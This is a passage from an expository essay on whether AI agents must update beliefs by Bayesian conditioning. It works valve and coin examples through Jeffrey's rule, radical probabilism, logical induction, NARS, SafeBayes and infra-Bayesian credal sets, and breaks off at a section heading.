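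Bales assumes that an AGI has probabilities and asks whether its choices will be orderly. Predicting that machines will condition on what they observe requires a further step, because trades that exploit a failure to condition are harder to arrange. The bettor in the valve example had to place the first bets before the spill, in the right direction, and return later to a machine still willing to sell. Few machines will meet such a bettor often enough for the losses to shape how they learn. A learner that predicts badly will spill tanks and fail at tasks long before that, and those failures create pressure to predict accurately by whatever method works.

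## The case for coherent learning without Bayes' law

Some philosophers hold that an agent can learn by methods other than conditioning without being irrational. They start from the difference between Bayes' law, which relates probabilities held at one time, and conditioning, which changes them. The philosopher Ian Hacking identified this difference in 1967. In his view, getting from Bayes' law to conditioning takes an assumption beyond the axioms of probability. The Dutch book over time was a later attempt to supply that assumption.

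### When conditioning is right

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, works out exactly when the step is correct. Let p stand for the agent's old probabilities, q for its new ones and E for the evidence. The new probabilities are the old ones conditioned on E if and only if

- the agent is now certain of E, so that q(E) = 1, and
- E bears on every hypothesis H as it did before, so that q(H | E) = p(H | E).

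If q(E) = 1, coherence makes q(H) equal to q(H | E), which equals p(H | E) if the probability of H given E has not changed. Jeffrey concludes that conditioning needs no justification beyond coherence when both conditions hold, and that nothing can justify it when either fails.

Both can fail. Suppose the valve agent sees a definite spill and then works out, from the pressure in the pipe, that a sound valve would spill three times in ten rather than once. The spill is now weaker evidence of a fault, so the agent should lower its probability of "faulty" from 0.556 to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.24), or 0.294. It should do so because it finished a calculation, even though it observed nothing after the spill.

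A learner may also change its probabilities without becoming certain of any statement. Jeffrey borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. Someone plays a record of an actor reading Shakespeare. A listener knows that the actor is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and gives each a probability of about 0.5. After hearing the voice, the listener gives Gielgud about 0.9. Something definite in the sound justified the change, but few listeners could say what it was, or would recognise an accurate description if somebody else wrote one, so most have no sentence to condition on. Jeffrey thinks most everyday recognition works this way, including recognising faces, handwriting and food.

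For such cases he gives a more general rule. If the evidence concerns whether E is true, then

q(H) = q(E) × p(H | E) + q(not E) × p(H | not E)

The agent averages what it would have concluded from E and what it would have concluded from "not E", weighting them by the new probabilities of E and "not E". If q(E) is 1, this is ordinary conditioning. Suppose the valve agent gets an unclear glimpse of the floor, which raises its probability of "spill" from 0.18 to 0.7. Its probability of "faulty" becomes 0.7 × 0.556 + 0.3 × 0.122, or about 0.43.

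| Valve | Outcome of the opening | Before the glimpse | After the glimpse |
|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | spill | 0.10 | 0.389 |
| faulty | no spill | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| sound | spill | 0.08 | 0.311 |
| sound | no spill | 0.72 | 0.263 |

The two rows with a spill grow by one factor and the other two shrink by another, so the ratio of "faulty" to "sound" within each pair stays the same. This is right only if the glimpse revealed nothing else about the valve. If it also showed a cracked seal, the rule would leave out what the crack indicates about the valve.

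An agent can always avoid this restriction by dividing the possibilities more finely. If it treats each of the four rows as a separate piece of evidence, any change fits the formula, provided no row rises from zero. Jeffrey points this out and says it amounts to starting from scratch. So his rule is useful only when the agent has reason to think that the evidence bore directly on a few possibilities and affected the rest through them. Others had shown that, given the new value for E and the unchanged bearing of E on everything else, the rule changes the old probabilities as little as possible on several measures of distance. Jeffrey thought this showed that the measures were sensible, and did not count it as a justification of his rule.

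The rule is awkward for a machine with several sensors. Suppose either of two independent cameras, used alone, would move "spill" from 0.18 to 0.7. If the agent sets "spill" to 0.7 after each image, the second image has no effect. If the second camera alone would instead have moved "spill" to 0.4, the final figure is 0.4 or 0.7, depending on which image the agent processed last. The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended recording the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds, a method known as virtual evidence. Going from 0.18 to 0.7 multiplies the odds of a spill by about 10.6. Two such cameras together raise "spill" to about 0.96, in either order. The agent needs only the factor from each camera and does not need to have assigned the image a probability beforehand.

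### Almost any change, but no predictable drift

Jeffrey called his wider position radical probabilism. He still considered himself a Bayesian in the sense of choosing actions by their expected utility, but not in the sense of learning by conditioning. Skyrms (1995), in *Convergence in Radical Probabilism*, describes the position as a form of fallibilism. On this description, degrees of belief play the role that philosophers usually give to knowledge, and learning need not make anyone certain of anything. In Jeffrey's phrase, it can be "probabilities all the way down, to the roots". Huttegger (2017), in *Radical Probabilism*, extends the position to learners of limited ability, whose methods may differ sharply from conditioning.

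On this view, an agent may move from almost any coherent set of probabilities to almost any other. The main restriction on a single step is that it may not raise a probability from zero. An agent is not irrational merely for changing its mind on reflection. The Dutch book argument over time doesn't apply to such an agent, because it works only if the agent has a settled plan for responding to the evidence.

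The agent may not, however, expect its probabilities to drift in a known direction. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold tomorrow:

P_today(H) = E_today[P_tomorrow(H)]

Here E_today is the average according to the agent's present probabilities. This requirement is the martingale property, named after the mathematicians' term for a fair game. Huttegger credits the principle to Skyrms, who generalised an earlier one by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A valve agent that conditions satisfies it. The agent expects to hold 0.556 with probability 0.18 and 0.122 with probability 0.82, and

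0.18 × 0.556 + 0.82 × 0.122 = 0.100 + 0.100 = 0.2

An agent now puts the probability that the valve is faulty at 0.2. It plans to move to 0.40 after a spill and 0.122 otherwise, so it expects its new probability to average 0.172. A bettor can take the difference from the agent using two contracts. Contract A pays 1 if the valve is faulty, and the agent buys it from the bettor for 0.2. Contract B pays whatever price the agent puts on contract A tomorrow. The agent expects that price to be 0.172, so it sells contract B to the bettor for that amount. Tomorrow the agent pays the bettor the new price of contract A under contract B, and the bettor uses the money to buy contract A back. The bettor keeps 0.028 whatever the new price is.

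The bettor can find this bet from the agent's present prices alone, without knowing its plan for each outcome. But the agent must put a price on its own future opinion and be willing to trade again tomorrow.

If the agent will know for certain whether the valve spilled, the property requires conditioning, because it must hold for every statement. For "faulty" alone, the agent could satisfy it by planning 0.40 after a spill and 0.156 otherwise. But the agent also gives "faulty and spills" a probability of 0.10 today, and that statement will have probability zero after a clean opening. To average 0.10, it must have probability 0.10 / 0.18 after a spill, which is the Bayesian figure. This fits Huttegger's description of conditioning as the only consistent rule for an agent that learns the truth of a factual proposition.

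More freedom appears when the agent may also change its mind for other reasons, as in the pressure calculation. Suppose the figure of 0.1 for a sound valve was a rough average. The agent thought there was one chance in three that the calculation would give 0.3, and two chances in three that it would show that sound valves never spill. If a spill happens and the calculation gives 0.3, "faulty" goes to 0.294. If a spill happens and the calculation gives zero, "faulty" goes to 1. Given a spill, the agent expects these results with probabilities 0.63 and 0.37, and

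0.63 × 0.294 + 0.37 × 1 = 0.556

up to rounding. The agent will not end up at 0.556 either way, but that is the average of where it expects to end up. A radical probabilist therefore follows Bayes' law on average, and may depart from it on any one occasion.

The martingale property also requires the agent to be certain that its beliefs will settle. Suppose a bettor buys a contract on "faulty" whenever the agent's price falls below 0.4 and sells it once the price rises above 0.6. Each completed swing earns the bettor at least 0.2. At worst, the price never recovers and the bettor loses what the last contract cost, which is less than 0.4. If the agent considers its prices fair, it must expect the bettor to gain nothing overall. So 0.2 times the expected number of completed swings cannot exceed 0.4, which means the agent expects at most two. It must therefore give probability zero to the price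 swinging between these levels for ever. The same reasoning works for any pair of prices, however close together.

This shows that the agent must expect to settle, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If a valve spilled about 27 times in 100, the original valve agent would keep swinging forever, even though it conditions correctly and considers such behaviour impossible.

The property also applies only to changes that the agent regards as learning. If it expects a memory fault to set its probability of "faulty" to 0.9 overnight, it has no reason to move toward 0.9 today. Van Fraassen's reflection principle has the same limit. It requires an agent that learned its own future probability to adopt it now, which is sensible only if the agent will reach that probability by sound thinking. The axioms do not specify which processes are sound. People can get by with a rough sense of the difference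 between thinking something over and being drunk, but a designer would have to decide which changes inside a machine count as thought and which as damage. Radical probabilism also explains little about where good changes of mind come from, so it does not provide a learning method that someone could program.

### Logical omniscience

Engineers can reasonably set aside doubts about whether observations are ever certain. A camera may be unreliable, but the bits that reach the program are definite, and the program can condition on having received them. Changes in belief that come from calculation are harder to handle.

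*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program might be unsure of the output because a hidden coin toss determines the input. Only an observation can settle that uncertainty. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, there is nothing to observe, and the person could remove the uncertainty by thinking for longer.

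Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, coherence requires that B be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2", because a mathematical truth follows from anything. So a coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. The valve agent failed it by assigning probability 1/3 to one result of the pressure calculation and 2/3 to the other. The correct result followed from physics and pipe measurements that the agent already accepted, so a strictly coherent agent would have given it probability 1 from the start.

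Conditioning can't fix this. A coherent agent already gives every theorem probability 1, so it learns nothing by conditioning on one. The same problem arises in the history of science. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the new theory. But astronomers were already practically certain of the orbit, so conditioning on it could hardly change their probabilities. The support came from Einstein working out that general relativity implied this orbit.

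The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that coherence conflicts with limited reasoning, and Hacking addressed the conflict in 1967. Some proposals require an agent to treat B as at least as probable as A only once it has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what probabilities the agent should assign before the proof, when it may already suspect that A implies B.

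### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction is one answer to that question. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the bettor in the Dutch book argument with many traders in an imaginary market, and require that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited money.

The market sells shares in sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and a price of 0.75 means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75 per cent. A slow deductive process adds theorems to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to set good prices for sentences before their proofs or refutations appear.

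A trader is a procedure that, for each day, produces a strategy for buying and selling at that day's prices. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to produce the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In one of the paper's examples, "1 + 1 = 2" is priced at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The trader buys four shares of the true equation, sells three of the false one and sells one of the conjecture, for a net cost of $2.47. Once the process has proved the equation, the four shares are worth $4 and the shares in its denial are worthless, so the trader is ahead by $1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false and by $0.53 if it is true.

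Exploitation requires more than a single profit like this. On day n, a trader's holdings have a value in each assignment of truth values that is logically consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, across all days, these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is a logical inductor.

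Each kind of systematic mistake gives some trader a way to profit. If a tenth of the digits of π are 7s and no efficient method predicts which, a reasoner that keeps pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at 30 cents will lose money to a trader who keeps selling small amounts. If the price of a sentence forever keeps rising above one level and falling below a lower one, a trader can keep buying low and selling high. The reasoner's prices therefore have to actually settle, not just be expected to settle by the reasoner.

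A sentence about the market can be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Buyers then profit below 50 cents, when the sentence is true, and sellers profit at 50 cents or more, when it is false. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the amounts traded to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm goes through the traders one by one and combines more of them each day into a single large trader. It then uses the same continuity to set prices that leave this combined trader no profitable trade.

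They prove that computable logical inductors exist, and that a long list of good properties follows from the criterion:

- The prices become coherent in the limit, so in the end a sentence is never more probable than its consequences.
- The reasoner learns patterns long before deduction can confirm each case. If a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, the reasoner comes to expect this without running the program each time.
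- Its probabilities become calibrated, which means that about 80 per cent of the sentences it prices near 0.8 turn out true.
- It forms accurate beliefs about its own current prices, and learns to trust its future prices more than its present ones.
- It has conditional probabilities that approximately obey Bayes' theorem.

The approximate Bayes' theorem in this list concerns how the reasoner's prices fit together. The reasoner does not get tomorrow's prices by conditioning today's.

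Garrabrant and colleagues check their method against seventeen properties that they or earlier writers had wanted in such a method. They designed it to meet only two, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and ten others followed. The best evidence that the condition about traders captures something about good reasoning is that so much follows from it. But some of the seventeen properties are incompatible with one another, and the method is not efficient and does not choose what to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues call its treatment of old evidence, such as Mercury's orbit, interesting but unclear.

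The results also give little idea of how long the learning takes, because the properties hold in the limit or with poor bounds on the speed of convergence. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. The criterion rules out only unlimited profit, so it allows any finite number of badly priced sentences. A logical inductor could misjudge the pressure calculation on the day the tank was about to overflow and still meet the criterion.

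### A larger space and a faster bettor

A Bayesian can reply that these departures from conditioning appear only because the description of the agent leaves something out, and that adding the missing item restores conditioning. In the case of the unclear glimpse, suppose the agent's camera labels an image "wet" after 85 per cent of spills and after 8 per cent of clean openings. The agent can be certain that it received this label, whatever happened on the floor. Conditioning on the label raises the probability of "spill" to 0.70 and of "faulty" to 0.43, the same figures that Jeffrey's rule gave.

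This seems a good answer for a machine with definite inputs. But the agent needs a probability for every possible input under every hypothesis, including all the ways that lenses, cables and image-recognition software can go wrong. Radical probabilists add that the reply can become trivial, because someone can represent almost any change of mind as conditioning by inventing an event, "whatever caused this change", and choosing its probabilities to give the right result. Bayes' law would then describe the change correctly, but it would not have helped anyone work out what the change should be.

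Calculation is a harder case for the Bayesian. The philosopher Daniel Garber proposed treating "this theory implies that observation" as one more fact that an agent can discover and condition on. The agent in the pressure example does something like this when it gives each possible result of the calculation a probability and averages over them. But only one of those results was consistent with what the agent already accepted, so it can condition on the result only by giving up full coherence. It also still needs a way to choose sensible probabilities for statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. Logical induction provides one, but it sets new prices by finding a balance among the traders rather than by conditioning. There may be several such balances, so the reasoner could not have looked up the new prices in an earlier table of probabilities.

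The remaining objection is that a radical probabilist escapes the Dutch book over time only while nobody who is allowed to bet can predict the agent's changes of mind. Anyone with a copy of a machine's program can run it to predict them. The machine itself generally cannot know the result of a long calculation without doing it, but a bettor with a faster computer can finish first. A bettor who finds that a sound valve spills three times in ten can sell the agent a contract on "faulty" for 0.556 just after a spill and buy it back for 0.294 once the agent finishes its own calculation.

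The usual answer is that a bettor who knows more can take money from anyone. Someone who has secretly inspected the valve can profit from an agent that conditions perfectly, and this doesn't make the agent irrational. Dutch book arguments therefore limit the bettor to the agent's own information. But this limit doesn't exclude the faster bettor, which has made no extra observation and has only thought more quickly about facts both sides share. If we allow bettors of unlimited speed, the only agent safe from them is a logically omniscient one, which no machine is. Yet we can't conclude anything about any agent from the arguments if bettors may not calculate at all.

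Logical induction protects only against traders whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. This limit was chosen partly for convenience, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter one would give a faster but less capable reasoner. Whatever the limit, an opponent that exceeds it may win an unlimited amount, and one within it may still win a limited amount before the prices improve. A Bayesian program that only approximates the exact calculation is similarly vulnerable to faster opponents.

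## The case that one probability distribution is not enough

Radical probabilists and logical inductors still give each statement a single probability. Other critics object to using a single number. They say that it does not show how much evidence an agent has, and that it forces an agent that understands only part of its environment to assign definite probabilities to the rest.

### Evidence that a probability does not record

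Since the 1990s, the AI researcher Pei Wang has been making the first complaint. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (Wang, 1993) distinguishes the explicit conditions of a probability from its implicit ones. An explicit condition is a statement the agent can condition on, such as "the valve spilled". The implicit condition is the background knowledge behind the prior, which for the valve might include a maintenance log, the manufacturer's figures and an engineer's hunch.

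Conditioning can only add explicit conditions, meaning yes-or-no statements to which the agent already gives a nonzero probability. Background knowledge doesn't have to meet these requirements. A designer can therefore build a rough statistic into the prior, but the agent may be unable to condition on the same statistic if it arrives later. Wang adds that if the agent has a finite list of statements, the number of new facts it can learn is less than half the number of statements on the list, because learning a fact also settles its denial.

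Jeffrey's rule accepts uncertain evidence, but Wang thinks it handles conflicting evidence badly. Suppose the valve agent's probability of 0.2 for "faulty" came from a maintenance log, and a colleague now reports a figure of 0.4 for valves of the same make. Under Jeffrey's rule, 0.4 replaces 0.2. A sensible agent would usually settle on a value in between, which would depend on how many valves each figure was based on and whether the colleague had read the same log. The agent can't recover any of this from the number 0.2.

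Wang makes the same complaint about methods that multiply the odds, such as Pearl's virtual evidence. The complaint seems wrong here, since a second camera strengthens what the first one showed rather than erasing it. But somebody still has to turn the colleague's report into a factor, and the right factor depends on the evidence behind both figures. Wang (2004) still concludes in *The limitation of Bayesianism* that a system needing to revise its beliefs must store more than one probability for each.

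His own reasoning program, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), stores two numbers. Let w be the amount of evidence about a statement and w+ the amount in its favour. The frequency f and the confidence c are

f = w+ / w

c = w / (w + k)

The constant k is the amount of new evidence that counts as the near future. *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Wang, 2001) sets k to 1 by default, so confidence is the amount of evidence the system already has divided by the amount it will have after one more unit arrives. Suppose one workshop has inspected four valves and found three faulty, while another has inspected 400 and found 300 faulty.

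| | 3 faulty of 4 | 300 faulty of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency f | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Confidence c | 4/5 = 0.800 | 400/401 = 0.998 |
| Range of f after one more valve | 0.600 to 0.800 | 0.748 to 0.751 |
| f after four more valves, all sound | 3/8 = 0.375 | 300/404 = 0.743 |

The two workshops have the same frequency, but if the next four valves from each were sound, the first workshop's frequency would halve and the second's would barely change. The range in the third row always has width 1 − c, so confidence measures how little the next piece of evidence can change the frequency.

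NARS combines two reports by adding up their evidence. If one report covers ten crows, nine of them black, and another covers four, three of them black, the combined report covers fourteen crows, twelve of them black, with a frequency of 0.857 and a confidence of 0.933. The order of the reports makes no difference. If the reports share some evidence, NARS usually can't separate the overlap, so it keeps only the report with the higher confidence.

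The program also has to act, and for that Wang turns the pair back into one number:

e = c × (f − 1/2) + 1/2

This moves the frequency closer to one half when there is little evidence. The betting rate on "faulty" would be 0.70 for the first workshop and 0.749 for the second. For each workshop, the rates for "faulty" and "not faulty" add up to 1, which protects the program from the simplest Dutch book.

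### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can reply to Wang that the agent can represent how much evidence it has. The probability that the next valve is faulty is a single number, but the agent can derive it from a probability distribution over the chance that valves of this make are faulty, and this distribution becomes narrower as evidence accumulates.

Suppose both workshops start by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If s of n valves have been faulty, Bayes' law puts the probability that the next one is faulty at (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. This gives 4/6, or 0.667, for the first workshop and 301/402, or 0.749, for the second. The standard deviation of the distribution, a measure of its width, is about 0.18 for the first workshop and 0.02 for the second. If each workshop then finds four more valves that are all sound, the predictions fall to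 0.40 and 0.741. Conditioning alone therefore produces nearly the behaviour that Wang wanted.

Wang knew of a similar reply from the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman, who had said that a standard deviation could capture how far an agent's expectations may change. Wang objects that if every test gives the same result, the standard deviation is zero however many tests there were. That is true of the standard deviation of the results, but the standard deviation of the distribution over chances shrinks as such tests accumulate. Starting from the same even prior, it is 0.24 after one valve is tested and found faulty, and 0.01 after a hundred are.

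The two approaches are closely related. Wang's betting rate e equals (w+ + k/2) / (w + k). With k = 2, the value he used in 1993, this is exactly Laplace's rule. With k = 1, it is what a Bayesian gets from a slightly different prior, and Wang acknowledges the resemblance. He also notes that his range for the near future matches the lower and upper probabilities that the statistician Peter Walley derived from a set of priors.

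Wang's remaining objection is philosophical. A distribution over chances seems to assume that there is a true chance that the agent is uncertain about, and Wang says that a system open to any new experience can't assume this. If the second-level probabilities are only estimates, they would seem to need a third level, and so on. De Finetti had an answer to this. He proved that if an agent thinks the order of the results doesn't matter, however many there are, its probabilities must be the same as if it had a distribution over an unknown chance. The agent doesn't have to believe that any such chance exists, so it doesn't need a third level.

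The remaining assumption is that order is irrelevant. If the factory has begun to use cheaper seals, recent valves are a better guide than old ones, but neither workshop's distribution can reflect this, no matter how much evidence comes in. Wang's counts ignore order too, so his method has the same problem. His broader point still holds, because conditioning can't add a possibility that the prior left out. An engineer can write a new prior and rerun the learner from the start, but this requires the full record of observations, which an agent that has kept only its current probabilities no longer has.

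### When every hypothesis is wrong

If a Bayesian learner gives the true environment any positive prior probability, however small, a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that its forecasts will eventually match the environment, at least for the course of action it actually follows. If the truth is not among its hypotheses, there is no general guarantee, and its forecasts can fail to match even a fair coin.

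Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time, and gives each a starting probability of one half. Each head is three times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the second by 3. Each tail divides those odds by 3. After h heads and t tails, the odds are 3^(h − t).

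| Heads minus tails | Odds of "3/4" against "1/4" | Probability of "3/4" | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 | 0.744 |
| 6 | 729 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.749 |
| −6 | 1 to 729 | 0.001 | 0.251 |

A small surplus of heads or tails makes the learner nearly certain of one hypothesis, and the surplus tends to grow with time. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, there is a 62 per cent chance that the odds are at least 729 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis or the other. After 10,000 tosses the chance is 96 per cent. The surplus is also sure to change sign eventually, so the learner keeps swinging from one near-certainty to the other. Its forecast is right when heads and tails are level, but this becomes steadily rarer, and most of the time the forecast is off by about 0.25.

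The learner starts with the correct forecast of one half because it gives the two hypotheses equal weight. It loses this forecast because each toss shifts weight towards one hypothesis or the other, and no toss is evidence for keeping the weights equal. Adding a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, would quickly solve the problem. Fifty heads in a hundred tosses would favour it over either of the others by about 1.8 million to one.

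Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss the same kind of coin with two hypotheses for the chance of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. If the real chance is 0.6, the learner settles on 0.8, the nearer value, but slowly. After 50 tosses, it still has about a one in ten chance of not favouring 0.8. If the real chance were 0.8, that would almost never happen.

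A longer list of hypotheses helps only if it contains something close to the truth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to a theory called infra-Bayesianism, applies Laplace's rule, which allows for every possible bias, to coins that follow a fixed pattern. If heads and tails simply alternate, the rule's forecast approaches one half, which misses the pattern but is the best forecast that any fixed bias can give. The introduction then applies the rule to a coin that gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. At the end of each run, the rule gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, but the next run, twice as long, consists entirely of the other side. The forecast probability of heads therefore keeps moving between about one third and two thirds.

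### A regression that fails with ordinary tools

Examples with a coin and two hypotheses are artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen tested whether linear regression, a standard statistical method, could fail in a similar way. Linear regression models an output as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. Their learner considered models with zero to 50 inputs, and each model assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. The learner had ordinary priors over the weights, the amount of noise and the number of inputs, and it averaged the models' predictions by their posterior probabilities.

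In the first experiment, the models were correct. The output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/40. The learner did very well. It found that four inputs mattered, and the 46 useless ones did no harm.

In the second experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen tossed a fair coin for each data point. If it landed heads, they generated the point as before, but with a noise variance of 1/20. If it landed tails, they set every input and the output to exactly zero. The average noise variance was still 1/40, and the best weights were the same as before. The only false assumption was that every point had equal noise. Half the points now lay exactly on the line the learner was supposed to find, which might have been expected to make the task easier.

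Instead, up to about 100 data points, the learner's average squared error was around three times that of the best model available to it. It favoured models with far too many inputs and greatly overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. It recovered with enough data, but recovery took longer when the researchers allowed 100 inputs instead of 50. This suggests that it might never recover if the number of inputs were unlimited. The experiment doesn't prove this, but Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that the failure can be permanent in a more contrived classification problem.

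The explanation resembles the coin. No single model can have small noise at zero and large noise elsewhere, as the data do, but an average of many models can if they all pass close to zero at the easy points and spread out everywhere else. The learner found such an average, made up of individually poor models. It outperformed the best single model on the measure that Bayesian learning optimises, the logarithm of the probability given to each outcome. If the learner's prior had been right, the chance of outperforming that model by so much would have been less than one in ten trillion. But the average's central predictions away from zero were poor.

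Whether this learner is reasonable in Holtman's sense therefore depends on the application. It gives good probabilities for outcomes like those in the data, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayesian learning is fine for that purpose. But this learner would badly mislead anyone who needs to know how the output responds to the inputs, as an agent choosing actions usually does.

They call their design "evilly chosen" and say that how much the effect matters in real data needs further study. The effect was weaker when the easy points were near zero rather than exactly zero. Cross-validation and two other standard ways of choosing a model also had severe problems with these data, so the effect is not unique to Bayesian methods.

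### Weakening the evidence

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to make the learner respond less strongly to data. They raise the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis, to a power η between 0 and 1:

new probability of h ∝ P(data | h)^η × prior probability of h

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". With η = 1 this is Bayes' law, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data.

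The difficulty is choosing η. Picking the value that gives the data the highest probability, which is the obvious Bayesian approach, leads back to values near 1 and the same bad predictions. SafeBayes instead goes through the data in order for each candidate η and scores how well the learner would predict each next point using only one hypothesis, drawn at random from its current posterior. It then chooses the η with the best total score. A learner can no longer score well by averaging hypotheses that each predict poorly, so SafeBayes lowers η when the posterior is spread over hypotheses that disagree.

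In the experiments with faulty models, most versions of SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayesian learning. They needed about twice as many data points as with correct models, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. With correct models, SafeBayes did slightly worse than the standard method in the main experiment, but better in one variant because the prior favored much larger weights than the true ones.

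Weakening the evidence by any fixed η above zero delays the swings but doesn't prevent them. With η = 0.1, a surplus of six heads gives the coin learner odds of about 1.9 to 1 instead of 729 to 1, and a forecast of 0.58 instead of 0.749. But a typical surplus after 10,000 tosses is around 100, which gives odds of about 59,000 to 1 even with the weakened evidence. Grünwald proved in 2012 that a version of SafeBayes converges on the best available hypothesis, but the proof requires a limit on how much the hypotheses can disagree about any outcome, and the regression models don't meet that requirement.

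The repair also conflicts with the betting argument for conditioning. The agent that multiplied its odds by the square root of the Bayesian factor was using this rule with η = 1/2. A bettor who knows its plan can take about 0.035 per unit from it whatever happens. Yet a learner that broke Bayes' law in the same way predicted much better in the regression experiment than one that obeyed it. The betting argument still holds there, but it concerns losses that are certain from the start, and the larger problem for the learner with the false assumption about noise was poor prediction.

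A Bayesian would prefer to add hypotheses with unequal noise. That is the better solution for anyone who has identified the problem, and a result that supposedly had a one in ten trillion chance is a strong hint that there is one. But conditioning doesn't require the learner to act on that hint.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism starts from the view that a learner's hypotheses can never include a complete description of the world. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and her co-authors developed it as part of a research programme on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the world is too complex for any learner to describe completely. The world includes the agent and its hardware, and an agent can't contain a perfect model of something more complex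 than itself. The same problem arises when two agents try to model each other.

A reader commenting under the post questions the second argument, on the grounds that a learner may be able to identify the right hypothesis without being able to simulate it. The commenter imagines a learner facing one of two functions on networks of points. One gives the size of the largest group in which all the points are connected to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can find out which function it faces by asking about one fully connected network, where the answers are obvious and different. Someone replied in the same discussion that such cases are contrived, and that it seems extremely unlikely that a list of hypotheses could be short enough to write down, usable by a learning machine, and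 also contain an exact description of the universe. The reply is convincing about the universe, but a narrow task such as running one valve may still have a short list that is close enough.

The infra-Bayesian remedy is to let a hypothesis be a credal set, which contains every probability distribution consistent with what the agent thinks it knows. Suppose a coin always lands heads on even-numbered tosses, while a process too complicated for the agent to model determines the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian hypothesis must also give probabilities for the odd tosses. A credal set can instead include every distribution in which the even tosses always land heads, with no restriction on the odd ones.

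Filling in the rest with guesses can ruin a learner's predictions about the part it can model. Suppose a Bayesian learner has two hypotheses about a coin. Hypothesis A gives heads a probability of 0.8 on even tosses and 0.9 on odd ones. Hypothesis B gives heads 0.2 on even tosses and 0.1 on odd ones. Even tosses actually land heads eight times in ten, as in A, but odd tosses always land tails. After ten typical tosses, the even ones favour A by 64 to 1 and the odd ones favour B by 59,049 to 1. The learner becomes nearly certain of B, so it predicts heads on even tosses with a probability of about 0.2 instead of 0.8. If A and B had assigned no probabilities to odd tosses, those tosses would have given the learner no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

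The action with the highest expected payoff may differ from one distribution in a credal set to another, so the agent needs another rule for choosing. In infra-Bayesianism, the agent finds each action's worst-case expected payoff, meaning the lowest that any distribution in the set gives, and takes the action for which this payoff is highest.

Suppose a valve agent puts the probability of "faulty" anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. Filling the tank is worth 1, a spill is worth −2, and calling a technician is worth 0.3 for certain. If q is the probability of "faulty", opening the valve has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.2q. This ranges from 0.58 down to 0.22, so it can fall below 0.3, and the agent calls the technician. An agent with a single prior of 0.2 opens the valve, because it calculates an expected value of 0.46.

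The post argues for this rule with a betting game. A powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and will ask the other player one of them. The player may refuse, or may answer and gain 1.1 if right and lose 1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer does not affect the truth, so he gives himself an even chance of being right and expects to gain 0.05. But Omega knows how he would answer each question, and it asks one he would get wrong if there is one. He is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so on average he loses 0.475 per round (0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475). Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might select questions. For any pair of answers, the worst case is a loss, so she refuses to play.

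The post uses the term "Dutch book" loosely here, because Bob can win any single round and loses reliably only over many. He could also avoid these losses by considering the hypothesis that Omega selects questions against him, which he would have good reason to do after a few dozen rounds. Either player could do better still by answering at random, if Omega couldn't predict the random choice. The game does show how much Bob depends on having thought of the right hypothesis in advance, while Ingrid is protected without having to know what Omega is doing.

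### Updating a set

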